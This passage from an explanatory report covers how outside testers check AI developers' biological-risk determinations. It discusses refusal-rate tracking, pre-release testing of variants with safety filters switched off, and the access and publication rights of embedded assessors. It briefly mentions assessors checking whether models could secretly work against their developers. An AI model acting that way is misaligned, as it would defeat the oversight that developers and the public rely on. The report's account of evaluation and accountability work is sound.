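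The dashboard is more useful for checking what happens after a determination. A system card covers a model's safeguards only around the time of release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular reruns of BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts. Each model gets one score for refusing the dangerous prompts and another for answering the harmless ones.

The scores can change quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro at first refused 46% of the prompts it should refuse, and later refused 74%. Nearly all the later refusals came from a filter outside the model, which suggests that Google had added or tightened one. xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on October 29, 2026, and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing almost all the dangerous ones.

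BioTIER gives outsiders a dated change in refusals to ask about, which they couldn't get from the card. A fall like Grok's doesn't prove that a company has broken a promise, because few frameworks include a minimum refusal rate and the company may have decided that its filter was blocking too much legitimate work. BioTIER also doesn't show how well the safeguards would hold up against someone determined to get round them.

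### Testing before release

The Frontier Model Forum describes three purposes for outside assessments: confirming a developer's claims, adding an independent method, and supplying expertise. SecureBio's work for OpenAI mostly serves the last two purposes.

SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. In April, it had access to GPT-5.5 for only a week.

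SecureBio tested variants of the same model with different levels of protection. One had no biological safeguards, another kept its refusal training but had its external filters switched off, and others had all the safeguards the public version would have. Testing with only the filters off shows whether the model's own refusals would still work if someone got past the filters. After release, outsiders normally have access only to the fully protected version.

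With its filters off, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the VCT, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. It did equally well on a revised VCT that is harder to pass through shortcuts, so the original score probably reflects real virology knowledge. It improved slightly on a test about human pathogens but did worse on molecular biology and very specialised knowledge. When the model without filters had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, its versions performed 77.9% to 106.6% as well as the originals.

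SecureBio also found that an early variant with the filters off rarely refused one kind of hazardous request, and OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all such requests. The fully protected variants had refused them throughout, so a reader of the finished card might never have suspected a problem. Outsiders who read the card or reran the tests after release would have been too late to get the problem fixed before the public had the model.

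#### Whether testers judge the threshold

SecureBio's main conclusion about GPT-6.2 Astra is that its results were mixed compared with earlier models, with no distinct step change in biological ability. This is consistent with OpenAI's decision to keep the classification at High, but SecureBio doesn't itself conclude that the model is High or that it falls short of Critical.

In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio called the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "a critical biosecurity consideration". SecureBio was using "critical" in its everyday sense, though someone who knows OpenAI's framework might read this as a finding that the model was Critical.

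SecureBio's results let readers check one part of the High verdict. A score of 61% is far above OpenAI's 31% line for the VCT, however one scores refusals. The results are less help with the Critical verdict, which depends on prediction tests built from other people's unpublished data. To judge that verdict, an outsider would need OpenAI's test results, its reasons for drawing the lines where it did, and probably a chance to question its staff.

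#### How independent the testers are

SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard for outside assessments from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Under its version of the rules, SecureBio chooses its own methods, discloses which model variants it tested and who paid, and never accepts funding that depends on the result. Developers see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information. They can't have a result removed because it makes them look bad, and SecureBio must state whether any removals affect its conclusions.

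The standard's rules are good, and the full report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a review against them. But SecureBio helped write the standard and reviewed its own work. It also depends on developers for access. A company that disliked its findings could invite someone else next time, and rules about funding would not prevent that.

SecureBio has less freedom at Anthropic. The Reuters report *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published by CNA, describes three levels of access for Anthropic's outside evaluators. SecureBio is at the lowest, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. This is in tension with SecureBio's rule that developers can't hide unfavourable results, because Anthropic could refuse to approve a report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish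 after the current review.

### Working inside the company

Outsiders often need access to internal documents to answer the most important questions about a disputed verdict, such as whether the company set the pass mark before it had the score, whether any staff disagreed with the verdict, and whether the company left out an inconvenient test. They have begun to get this access, but mostly for risks other than biology.

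#### Government institutes

Several governments have institutes that test AI models. In its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now concentrates on the science of measuring what models can do.

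Government testers could be especially valuable in biology because they may have access to classified knowledge of real weapons programmes. They have sometimes checked a point that outsiders could raise but not check themselves. Righetti suggested that o1-preview might do better on Cloning Scenarios with the right software, then added the result of a pilot study in which the US institute had tried something similar. The software had no clear effect on that test, which slightly strengthened OpenAI's position.

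OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a section from the UK AI Security Institute, but it concerns how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. The institute had limited time and couldn't finish its tests of Astra working as an agent. Readers who see a government institute named in a card should therefore check what it tested before being reassured by its involvement.

#### METR at Anthropic

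In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The METR staff can't access customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture.

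METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified. If Anthropic redacted a pass mark, for example, METR couldn't reveal the number but could warn readers that the conclusion depended on it.

METR had already reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report with less access. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had five passages that the public couldn't read, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on private evidence, so readers could tell which parts they had to take on trust.

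The terms don't explicitly exclude biology, but METR's access is modelled on that of an alignment colleague, while SecureBio has been given the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. SecureBio therefore has the most biological expertise but the least access. That chapter needs a thorough outside reading. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for those chats for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this itself, and nobody could have discovered it by reading a system card.

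*Review of the CB risk determination*, the outside critique of Anthropic's determination for Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. It calls for, at a minimum, an outside reviewer who can see all the private data behind the determination and ask follow-up questions. SecureBio has already done much the same for a Risk Report, so the request is modest. But major models come out more often than Risk Reports, so the reviewer would need to be able to start at short notice.

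#### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four assessors that will work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, which include checking whether models could secretly work against their developers and looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, but don't include biology.

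Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

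Suppose an employee mentions that a team moved a pass mark after seeing a model's score. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and no document proved it, Apollo would have to leave it out. Apollo could still tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how this limited its conclusions. This gives readers some protection, but they wouldn't learn what the employee had said.

Critics also think the access is too narrow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards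 exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

The table compares the access and publication rights of four of these reviewers.

| Reviewer | Access | Who decides what to publish | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
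| SecureBio at OpenAI | Unreleased variants of a model, for one to three weeks | SecureBio, after removing confidential business information | Yes |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a Risk Report | Anthropic has to approve | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff have | METR, with narrow redactions it can criticise | Not its main subject |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and approved staff | Apollo, with redactions and limits on using what staff say | No |

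No reviewer in the table is assigned to review biology and also has an insider's access, and the companies choose all of the reviewers. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic had become more open during the talks. The most useful addition would be a biology reviewer working on the same terms as METR, who could check the history of a pass mark without publishing anything hazardous.

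### Questions to ask about any determination

A reader with nothing but the published documents can still ask:

1. Which threshold is the verdict about, and which version of the framework was in force that day?
2. Does the developer claim that the model has the capability, that it lacks it, or only that it can't rule it out?
3. What could people do without the model, and which year's tools does that comparison assume?
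4. What score on each test would have counted as strong evidence either way, and did the developer choose it before seeing the results?
5. How did the developer combine the results, and which results would have led to a higher verdict?
6. Which variant of the model did the testers use, how long did it have, and how did they count refusals?
7. Has anyone measured whether the model helps real people, and was it this model or an older one?
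8. Who outside the company has seen the evidence it withheld, and could they publish their disagreement without its permission?
9. What does the verdict oblige the developer to do, and are those safeguards still working today?
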